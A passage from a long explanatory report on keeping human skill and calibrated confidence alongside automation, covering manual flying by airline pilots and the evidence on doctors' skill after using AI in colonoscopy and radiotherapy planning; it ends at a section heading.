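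Gillen found no significant difference in grades between pilots of smaller airliners, who might make 12 to 15 take-offs and landings in 20 hours of flying, and pilots of large long-haul aircraft, who typically made two. With only 18 pilots in one group and 12 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the long-haul pilots had more experience of older aircraft. Still, the result is a reason not to count every take-off and landing as practice at unaided flying.

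### Why practice can feel better than it is

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the theory of self-efficacy, argued that people build self-efficacy mainly through mastery experience, which means succeeding at something difficult. He thought they also draw on watching people like themselves succeed, on encouragement from others, and on their own physical reactions, such as a racing heart.

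Unaided practice can build confidence by letting people experience success, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as success. If nobody shows an operator her results, she may count every session that ends without an accident. Most sessions end that way, because small errors in ordinary work usually have no consequences. She can be ten degrees off the right temperature a hundred times without anything going wrong, and feel that she succeeded each time.

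Repetition also makes a task feel easier, even when people do it wrong. Someone who practises a bad technique becomes quicker and more comfortable with it. If a colleague or a background system quietly corrects his mistakes, he may not know he made any. His confidence then rises for reasons that have little to do with his ability.

In Prinzel's study, nobody told the participants how well they had done on the vigilance task. Half of them finished more confident than the rest, but they had not done any better. The study shows that people with similar skill can have very different opinions of it when they haven't seen their results. It can't show how common this is, because Prinzel selected people of similar ability.

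Feedback on outcomes can also mislead people. Yang and colleagues describe outcome bias, the tendency to think worse of a decision when it happens to end badly. A pilot can fly an unsafe approach and still land smoothly, and a doctor can examine a scan carelessly on a day when there is nothing to find. Useful feedback compares what the person did with a standard.

Bandura also warned against making practice too easy. People who have known only easy successes come to expect quick results, and failure soon discourages them. To gain lasting confidence, they have to overcome some difficulty by persisting. But early failures, before people firmly believe in their ability, can destroy their confidence. Practice should therefore start where people can mostly succeed and get harder from there.

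### Predict, perform, compare, adjust

The following procedure combines Bandura's account with the calibration scores described earlier. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure, so an organisation should try it on one task first.

1. Choose one task and a standard that an observer or a computer can check. "Keep the temperature within two degrees for five minutes" will do, but "control the temperature well" will not.
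2. Before each attempt, have the person write down the chance that they will meet the standard, as a percentage. They should do this privately, since people who have to announce a prediction to their colleagues may be modest or show off.
3. Switch off the automation, including any display that tells people what to do next. If they will still have that display when the automation fails, leave it on for some attempts and score those separately.
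4. Straight afterwards, show the person the measured result next to the prediction. If they missed the standard, show where they first went wrong, so that they can improve their skill as well as their opinion of it.
5. After about 20 attempts, work out the person's calibration score.
6. Adjust the difficulty. If the person meets the standard more than about nine times in ten, make the task harder with a less familiar fault, less time or a second task. If they meet it less than half the time, make it easier or give them some instruction. These limits are rules of thumb.

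Twenty attempts are a better test than ten, which leave too much to luck. Suppose an operator predicts a 90% chance of success every time and succeeds in seven attempts out of ten. If his true chance were 90%, he would still do that badly about one time in 14. If he succeeds in 14 out of 20, the success rate is the same, but with a true chance of 90% he would do that badly only about one time in 90. The attempts can be spread over a month. At three minutes each, five a week take 15 minutes.

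Overconfident and underconfident people can do the same exercises, but the trainer should talk to them differently. An operator who predicted a 90% success rate and achieved 70% needs to see which attempts surprised him. He may be right about normal conditions and wrong about only one kind of fault, in which case he should practise that fault. Someone who predicted 50% and achieved 80% needs to see a list of her successes, with the difficult ones marked. The list is more convincing than telling her that she is doing fine. Making the task easier would give her a reason to discount the result.

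The trainer should compare predictions and results again whenever the difficulty changes, because people may not notice how much harder the task has become. A drop in confidence then isn't a failure of the programme if the person's success rate has dropped by the same amount.

Some sessions should also have people decide whether to work by hand, because if they learn only to take control, the most confident among them may keep it too long. The trainer can add tasks until the person has more than they can manage, offer automation for one of the tasks, and then score performance on all of them. Someone who refuses the help and lets the gauges drift should see that result as clearly as a missed temperature.

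## Manual flying on airline routes

Airlines have probably spent longer than any other industry trying to fit unaided practice around automated work. Pilots switch off the autopilot on ordinary flights to keep their skills up, and regulators publish advice on when they should do so. Researchers have tested airline pilots in simulators, but mostly to measure how well they fly and rarely to measure their attention or confidence.

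### Degrees of manual flying

"Flying by hand" can mean several things, because pilots can switch off an airliner's automatic systems separately. These systems include the autopilot, the autothrottle (autothrust on some aircraft), the flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer, and the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map.

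| Systems left on | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| All of them | Programs the route and watches |
| Flight director, autothrottle and flight computer | Steers where the flight director points |
| Flight director and flight computer | Steers where the flight director points and sets the power |
| Flight computer only ("raw data") | Reads the basic instruments, decides where to steer, steers and sets the power |
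| None | Does all of that, and works out the aircraft's position from radio beacons |

Pilots mostly practise the easier forms of manual flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots what they did to keep their skills sharp. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two ever switched off the flight director as well, and none practised navigating by radio beacons alone. In IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a much larger survey by the airlines' trade association, 53% of the 3,113 pilots who answered the question said they never flew an approach with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off.

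Recency rules, which limit how long pilots can go without flying, don't distinguish between these versions. Casner and colleagues trace the American rules to research on forgetting, especially a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees kept most of their skill at reading the instruments and moving the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. The rules reflect this difference by allowing pilots to go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

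Regulators probably chose to count flights, landings and months because they wanted to limit forgetting and could check these counts in a logbook. A logbook shows that a pilot landed on a given day, but not whether they were watching the airspeed during the descent or how confident they felt. It also doesn't show whether the pilot flew the whole descent by hand or only the last minute.

### Good hands, poor navigation

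Casner's team tested the 16 pilots in a 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. A second pilot carried out routine tasks when asked but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or when the course indicator went to the end of its scale. On the final approach, there were few such errors even with raw data. Pilots had more trouble during the missed approach. With the flight director on, they got the speed wrong in 2 of 32 attempts, and without it in 12 of 32. (One sentence in the paper gives this comparison the wrong way round, but the table is clear.)

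The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a radio beacon, and fifteen could fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged when to break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error.

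The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, only 56% diagnosed the fault. (This was the hardest fault to diagnose, according to the table in Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015), although the text calls it the easiest.) When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

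Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better at any of this. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

### Attention in the simulator

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. When everything was automated, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time. This fell to 11.7% when they steered by hand with the flight director, and to 6.9% when they steered by hand with raw data. Part of the difference may have come from the phase of flight, because the autopilot was on only during the arrival, while the manual flying also included the busier approach and missed approach. But the results for navigation were similar. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time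 with the flight computer and 5% without it.

These effects, like those in the gauge-watching experiments, occur over minutes. They show what pilots are thinking about while they fly by hand, but not that hand flying one day makes a pilot better at supervising the autopilot the next.

The study also found that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed (0.76). Mind wandering was not related to errors in steering or holding speed. Casner and colleagues think that some pilots keep practising navigation in their heads by closely following what the flight computer is doing, while others leave navigation to the computer and gradually forget how to do it.

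If that is right, paying attention helps pilots keep their skills, which is almost the reverse of the claim that practice keeps them attentive. But pilots who were distracted in the simulator could have made more errors that day without having lost any skill. Conscientiousness may also explain some of the correlation, if more conscientious pilots both concentrate better and study harder. The measured correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers did not ask the pilots to rate their confidence.

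### Recent practice

Casner's team found no reliable link between recent practice and how well pilots flew by hand on the arrival or the approach, though 16 pilots are too few to rule one out. In a larger study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a raw-data approach along the radio beams that lead to a runway, and measured how far each pilot strayed from the beams. The sample had equal groups of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school.

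The two studies used different standards, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Casner's finding that hand control was largely intact. A pilot who wobbles halfway across the course indicator makes a considerable error by the standard of *Flying the Needles* but none by Casner's. Casner's study also had no comparison group of well-practised pilots. Hand flying can become noticeably rougher and still be good enough for an ordinary approach. According to Casner and colleagues, a 2010 study by Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues on pilots' handling and recent flying also found some rustiness but few errors that would matter in operation.

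Gillen's study of 30 pilots found no significant difference between long-haul and short-haul crews, but it was much smaller than Haslbeck and Hoermann's. Haslbeck and Hoermann didn't randomly assign pilots to fleets, so the two fleets may differ in more than practice. Even so, lack of practice is the most likely explanation for the difference they found, because long-haul pilots get very little.

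The Flight Safety Foundation has published an estimate that long-haul pilots can fly around 900 hours a year, very little of it by hand. Suppose, for example, that a pilot flies 900 hours in 90 ten-hour flights. Flights this long carry extra pilots, so she makes the take-off and landing on only one flight in three, or 30 a year. She steers by hand for about a minute on departure, including the take-off run, and for another minute and a half on arrival, after switching off the autopilot at 1,000 feet. In total, she flies by hand for about 75 minutes a year.

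| Invented pilot | Hours a year | Take-offs and landings as the pilot flying | Minutes by hand | Share of flying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haul, only what is necessary | 900 | 30 | 75 | 0.14% |
| Long-haul, plus one longer manual approach a month | 900 | 30 | 195 | 0.36% |
| Short-haul, only what is necessary | 600 | 200 | 500 | 1.4% |

The longer approach in the second row starts at about 10,000 feet and adds ten minutes of hand flying. Doing this once a month more than doubles her total, though she still hand-flies less than half as much as the short-haul pilot who does nothing extra. If she keeps the flight director on throughout, none of those 195 minutes is raw-data flying. She would also go most months without practising navigation or fault-finding, the skills that were weakest in Casner's study.

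Neither *Flying the Needles* nor the 2010 study, as Casner's team cites it, offers evidence on attention or confidence.

### What pilots say about their confidence

A working paper for the 2019 assembly of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, proposed a panel on training and licensing that would recommend ways to maintain manual flying skills. It also urged countries to reduce "automation dependency". The panel later found that lack of confidence in manual skills contributes to this dependency. This fits the idea that low confidence and lack of practice reinforce each other, but low confidence may be only a small factor, and the finding doesn't establish that manual flying would restore it.

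IATA's survey went to more than 8,000 people, and 5,650 pilots responded, though about two-fifths of them skipped many of the later questions. Of those who answered, 37% said they had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot. Some blamed a lack of confidence or practice. Others mentioned fatigue, bad weather, busy airspace, company policy or fear of punishment. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on after a long night flight may be using good judgment.

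IATA also asked pilots what they would do if they lost track of the situation with the autopilot on, and 79% said they would keep the automation engaged. When asked why, 96% said that it reduced their workload and only 5.7% cited a lack of confidence in their manual flying. The 5.7% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many pilots lack confidence, because the question was about a moment when keeping the autopilot on is often sensible, and few professional pilots like to admit that they doubt their flying.

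About 68% of the pilots rated their manual flying as good or very good, and less than 4% called it weak or insufficient. IATA says that instructors' grades from simulator sessions were lower. The comparison is rough, because IATA didn't match individual pilots with their grades and the instructors had also seen them handle emergencies. But the gap resembles Gillen's finding about pilots who overrated their skills, and the high self-ratings don't fit well with IATA's conclusion that there is a "general sense of lack of confidence".

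Confidence also depended on the task. About 45% of pilots felt less competent at handling flight control failures and 32% at flying by hand at high speed and altitude, but only 9% at basic control of pitch and thrust. Ordinary manual approaches mostly exercise skills that pilots already feel sure of. Pilots can't safely practise control failures with passengers on board, and the rules often require the autopilot at cruising altitude, so a programme to improve confidence in these tasks needs a simulator. Yet only 18% of those who answered said their manual training covered the cruise.

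IATA recommends regular manual flying partly to reinforce confidence, and some pilots commented that it had reinforced theirs. Their comments are self-reports, with no measurement of confidence before and after.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a newer survey of airlines rather than pilots. Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant, presented the results at the EATS 2025 training conference. His company questioned heads of training and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Thirty percent admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their own pilots flew by hand. One comment was that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones. The loop could explain this, but captains or company rules may also give junior pilots fewer chances to fly by hand.

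Advani argued that flying real aircraft builds confidence in a way that is hard to reproduce in a simulator. He may be right, but this was his professional opinion, and his survey did not measure it. He planned another survey, an anonymous one, for 2026.

### What regulators advise

*Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights "to maintain proficiency". The FAA says every pilot should know where the aircraft is and where it should be going, and be fully capable of flying it there by hand. It warns that policies covering only the use of automation can make the automation, rather than the pilots, seem responsible for the flight path. The circular isn't binding, but the FAA lists it as active.

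The European Union's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 23, 2025), a non-binding bulletin that revises one from 2013, encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger and cargo flights. But EASA thinks the American circular allows for extensive manual flying, and says that airlines should first assess carefully when pilots can practise. Airlines should consider the phase of flight, workload, altitude, weather, traffic, air traffic control procedures and the crew's experience, and then write the conditions into their manuals.

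Both regulators treat manual flying mainly as a way to maintain skill. The FAA's circular covers monitoring in a separate chapter and stresses that monitoring is part of managing the flight path. Following either document will not by itself show an airline whether its pilots have become more attentive or better at judging their own ability.

Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* proposes a more detailed programme that combines simulator exercises with hand flying on ordinary flights in safe conditions. This programme too aims to preserve skill and so reduce accidents in which pilots lose control.

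### Deciding when to fly by hand

IATA advises crews to assess the risks and then agree on a plan before they fly manually. The following procedure combines that advice with EASA's factors. The limits are examples, and an airline should set its own.

1. Choose what to practise. "I'll fly from 8,000 feet with the autopilot and autothrottle off and the flight director on" is a plan. Someone who hasn't flown by hand for months should leave more of the systems on at first.
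2. Check the weather. Leave the autopilot on in poor visibility, strong gusts, wind shear or heavy turbulence.
3. Check the traffic and the route. Avoid congested airspace, unfamiliar airports and any procedure that requires the autopilot.
4. Have both pilots say how tired they are, the junior one first. If either is tired, don't practise. This applies to the pilot who isn't flying too, because hand flying adds to his work.
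5. Brief the flight. Agree on when each system will go off, who will watch what, and whether a person or the autothrottle is controlling the speed. The Asiana 214 crew got that last point wrong.
6. Agree on when to stop. Reasons might include a speed error of more than 10 knots that doesn't shrink at once, a missed radio call, a change of runway, any warning, or either pilot asking to stop. The pilots then switch the automation back on and check that it is doing what they want. If the approach is no longer stable, they break it off.
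7. After landing, spend two minutes comparing the flight with the plan. The other pilot should mention anything that both of them noticed late.

Long-haul pilots will often fail the fourth step on arrival, since they may have been up all night. They can practise on departure instead, when they are fresh, if the airspace is quiet enough.

Pilots can also practise navigation with the autopilot on. Before checking the computer's answer, a pilot can work out where the aircraft is, what comes next and when to start the descent. This takes little time and adds hardly any risk. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring of this kind, but they doubt that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. An airline that tries this should test whether it works.

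### Obstacles and replies

Many airlines discourage manual flying or ban most of it. In IATA's survey, 31% of the pilots who described their airline's policy said they were supposed to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after take-off and leave it on as long as possible. Over half of these pilots were based in the Middle East and North Africa. Airlines have decent reasons for these policies, since automation flies precisely and gives the crew more time to watch everything else. But EASA points out that pilots still have to fly manually when the automation fails, or when an aircraft departs with part of it out of service. Under a strict ban, a pilot in that situation could be flying manually for a long stretch for the first time in years.

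A ban on manual flying would be easier to defend if pilots got the missing practice in the simulator. However, 60% of the pilots in IATA's survey said that manual flying took up less than a fifth of their regular training, and many said they got about half an hour of it per session. An airline that isn't ready to lift its ban completely could start by allowing manual approaches in good weather at a few quiet airports.

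Pilots also avoid hand flying because they are afraid of getting into trouble. Airlines routinely analyse recorded flight data with software that flags flights outside set limits. A pilot flying by hand is more likely to stray slightly outside them, and some pilots told IATA that their employers respond with warning letters or worse. One said it was safer for his job prospects to "stick with the automatics". Managers in Advani's survey described the same fear. These are comments, so they don't show how much practice the monitoring prevents, but pilots plausibly practise less when their employer may punish them for small errors.

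Airlines should keep the monitoring, because it is one of the few ways to find out whether manual flying is going well. IATA recommends using the data without punishing pilots. EASA wants airlines to track the number, size and pattern of deviations and adjust their policies accordingly. An airline could let crews record that they were practising. It could also remove names before anyone outside a small safety team sees the data, and give the training department the overall trends. Pilots would still have to abandon an unstable approach, and the airline should count doing so promptly as good judgment.

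The objection about passengers is harder to answer, because passengers bear some of the risk of a pilot's practice but don't benefit directly. Pilots told IATA that hand flying leaves less attention for radio calls and checklists, and makes the other pilot busier and worse at monitoring. Most didn't blame manual flying for unstable approaches, but this is only mildly reassuring, since many of them rarely fly by hand and others choose easy conditions when they do.

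Suppose a pilot flies 12 extra manual approaches a year and has to take over from failed automation once every two years. She then flies 24 practice approaches for each takeover, so practice makes her passengers safer overall only if it reduces the risk during a takeover by more than 24 times the risk it adds to each practice approach. That could well be true if she practises on clear, quiet days, when she can switch the autopilot back on at any moment, but it is much less likely in fog. None of the studies above measured either risk, which is a good argument for EASA's caution about conditions and for practising anything dangerous in a simulator.

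Advani calls simulators forgiving and says they lack real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise. About half of the pilots in IATA's survey disagreed that simulator training alone was enough to improve manual flying. Some added that flying feels different when a mistake has no consequences.

Planned manual flying on a real flight doesn't involve much surprise, since the pilot decides when to switch off the autopilot. Real flights can provide realistic conditions and regular repetition, but a simulator can surprise her with a failure, such as an autothrottle that quietly stops working. In IATA's survey, 92% of pilots wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes from automatic to manual flight.

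## Clinical practice without AI

Pilots can practise without automation in a simulator or wait for a clear day. A doctor who turns off an AI tool to stay in practice usually does so while examining a patient, who may receive worse care as a result. A clinic therefore needs to know whether working with AI makes doctors perform worse without it, and whether unaided practice would prevent this.

Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, because clinics already count what doctors find. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. A doctor who stops looking carefully will probably have a lower rate, although the rate doesn't measure attention directly.

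### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that in late 2021 joined a trial of an AI tool for spotting growths. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors who were getting used to AI still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to learn the tool.

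The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The last row shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be chance. The doctors may have become worse at looking, or something else may have changed at the centres that winter.

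### Objections and replies

The patients in the two periods differed. More of them were men in the second period (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, as the researchers point out. But their median age was also three years lower, and age matters more. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, the detection rate still fell. That adjustment is reasonable, but it treats a patient of 61 like one of 85. The records also gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, which no statistical adjustment can make up for.

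Workload is a more complicated objection. The centres did 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres gave the free slots to people on waiting lists. The doctors may not have been much busier overall, since they had stopped doing screening examinations, which the study didn't count. But people from a waiting list may be less likely to have adenomas than those the centres had seen first. The researchers list the change as a possible confounder but offer no way to correct for it.

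The researchers also had no withdrawal times, which is probably the most damaging gap in the study. Doctors do most of their looking while they slowly pull the instrument out, and they miss more if they hurry. With these times, the researchers could have checked whether the doctors were rushing.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, repeat the objection that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous ones). But both results can be consistent with a loss of skill. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a 20% drop that nearly matches the fall in the detection rate, but this measure is noisier. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but a fall of a fifth would have been only about 0.01, and the margin of error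 was 0.03 either way. The study was too small to show whether doctors missed more advanced adenomas.

The fall was also very uneven. The five women doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the five women. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest. The researchers mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain the pattern across centres, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the average, because nobody chose these centres for their good results that autumn.

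Comparing the results with a few centres that never received the AI would have resolved much of this uncertainty, because those centres would have had the same winter and the same suspension of screening.

In December 2025, the journal printed letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title, and a reply from Budzyń and two co-authors. In the reply, they call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine". They add nothing about the patients, the workload or the withdrawal times. Clinics shouldn't treat the fall as established, since even the researchers who found it don't.

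### Japan and Norway

Doctors at a Japanese centre also alternated between working with and without AI, but for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, report that the centre put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. They analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

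The most useful follow-up is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies each time. The researchers counted how often doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

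| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed reliably worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but this remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six doctors found less than at the start, five found more and two found about the same.

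These results are reassuring, but they have limits. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase; one did only 14. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. Some doctors found its sound alert disturbing and may have tried to ignore it, which would have made them less likely to become dependent on it.

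Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason why the Norwegian results differed from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI does make doctors look less carefully, the effect may wear off once they stop using it. Consecutive weeks without AI might then help more than the same number of days spread through the year. No study has compared the two schedules, and the Norwegian results can't show whether doctors recover, because they showed no initial decline.

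### Skill, attention or motivation

If the fall in detection in Poland was real, lost skill seems the least likely cause. These doctors had been looking for adenomas for decades, and it would be strange if they forgot what one looks like in three months while still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

Attention is a better candidate. In the small eye-tracking study that Rosenbluth mentions, doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. A habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear could carry over to days without AI. Shazia Siddique, who discussed the Polish study in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, also thinks vigilance can slip once the AI is off. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest a kinder explanation, that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths put more effort into other things, such as exposing every part of the bowel wall. On days without AI, they have to put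 that effort back into spotting growths.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A doctor might, for example, think that the days with AI matter more. This is possible, but nobody asked the doctors whether they felt this way.

A fourth explanation is a change in response criterion. The doctors may have seen as many suspicious spots as before but wanted more evidence before removing one. If so, they would also have removed fewer harmless growths. Laboratory reports would show this, but the study doesn't say how many harmless growths were removed.

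The Polish centres might be able to learn more from data they already have. The date decided whether the AI was on, so some days without AI came straight after a run of days with it, and others came after several days without. If doctors carry over a way of looking from AI days, they should do worst just after a run of them. If they have lost skill, the last few days should matter much less than the total time since the AI arrived. If the patients were different, neither should matter. The study may be too small to show these patterns, but a larger trial with the same design wouldn't be.

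In the second period of the Polish study, doctors did 47% of the 1,382 colonoscopies without AI, or about 34 each in three months. Few practice programmes would offer nearly as much. Detection fell anyway, so whatever the cause, an AI-free morning every other week is unlikely to prevent a decline.

But the doctors got no feedback on those colonoscopies. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, so she has no reason to change how she searches. Practice that shows her what she missed might work better.

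### Doubt in a radiotherapy department

None of the colonoscopy studies measured self-confidence. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It reports a year-long study of cancer specialists at a North American hospital system with five sites, where staff had begun to use an AI tool that drafts radiotherapy plans. These plans set out how to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy organs around it. The researchers worked with 42 doctors, physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists (who draw up the plans). They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which someone thought aloud while using the tool.

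Planning became about 15% faster, and people felt more confident at first, but some later described losing confidence in their own judgment. One physicist, who reported always checking the AI, said, "[I] sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." A dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

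This evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what people noticed and worried about but not how much their skill or confidence changed. The researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to, but the paper gives no earlier timings. During the year, the researchers also added a feature to the tool that showed who had changed a plan and why, so the staff weren't using the original tool throughout.

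The physicist's self-doubt was sensible if the AI is usually right when the two disagree. To find out, the department would have to record disagreements and have colleagues judge both plans without knowing which one was the AI's. This would take some work, because several plans can be acceptable for the same patient.

A few people had invented their own practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI and called it "sharpening the blade". The paper describes this person as a radiation oncologist but labels the quotation as a physicist's. Another had the team guess what the AI would produce before they ran it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet is cheap and sounds like fun, but it rewards people for thinking like the AI, even when the AI is wrong. It would be better practice for people to write down the plan they would choose themselves and then discuss the differences.

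When another physicist argued for protected time to plan by hand, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But the time lost is fairly small. If a plan takes four hours by hand and the AI saves 15% of that, one manual plan a week adds 36 minutes of work, or about 31 hours a year. The risk to the patient is also small, because colleagues can compare the manual plan with the AI's before treatment.

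### Sessions with the AI off

A clinic can give doctors practice without AI in at least four ways: it can switch the AI off for some sessions, have doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's, give them recorded cases with known answers, or use simulation.

Switching the AI off is the easiest measure to arrange. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it in one letter, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees in another. Neither letter offers evidence that it works. The results from Poland, Japan and Norway provide only indirect evidence, because none of those studies compared doctors who had AI-free sessions with doctors who used AI all the time.

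Practising colonoscopy without AI takes almost no extra staff time. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI lengthens withdrawal of the colonoscope by between 9 and 34 seconds on average, so sessions without it should be slightly shorter. Patients bear the disadvantage of unaided practice.

A clinic that does 2,000 colonoscopies a year would do 200 without AI if it set aside 10% for unaided practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

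patients whose adenomas go unfound = 200 × 0.081 ≈ 16 a year

That may be too high. In Poland, the rate was only 2.9 points higher on days with AI than on days without it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports a difference of 2.2 points across 17,604 routine colonoscopies. The study didn't randomize the use of AI, so its figure is less trustworthy than a trial's, but it comes from ordinary practice.

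| Estimate of what AI adds | Percentage points | Patients a year with unfound adenomas |
|---|---|---|
| 20 randomised trials | 8.1 | 16 |
| Polish centres, days with and without AI | 2.9 | 6 |
| 17,604 routine colonoscopies | 2.2 | 4 |

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without it. Even if so, patients seen on a day without AI still lose the full benefit measured in the trials, whatever its cause. They would lose less only if practice restored the doctors' old performance.

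Most of these 4 to 16 patients would miss the removal of something small. In the routine colonoscopies, AI made no significant difference to advanced adenomas. In the Japanese study, doctors found more invasive cancers without AI (31, compared with 16 with it). Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to matter much, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way. The team's answer is more convincing, but there is still no sign in these numbers that patients examined without AI miss out on the serious findings.

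AI also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more growths that turn out to be harmless, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. No randomised trial has shown that it prevents cancers or deaths. Missing 16 adenomas is therefore a real harm, but a much smaller one than missing 16 cancers.

If the AI is on for the other 1,800 patients, AI-free practice is worthwhile only if it makes doctors better at working with the AI, for example by catching growths that it misses. To find adenomas in 16 more of those patients, the clinic would have to raise its detection rate by 0.9 percentage points, or by only about 0.2 points on the lowest estimate. Nobody has shown that AI-free sessions achieve even the smaller increase. A clinic that tries such sessions should choose them by date, as the Polish centres did, so that doctors can't keep the AI on for the patients who worry them.

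### Reading first, recorded cases and simulation

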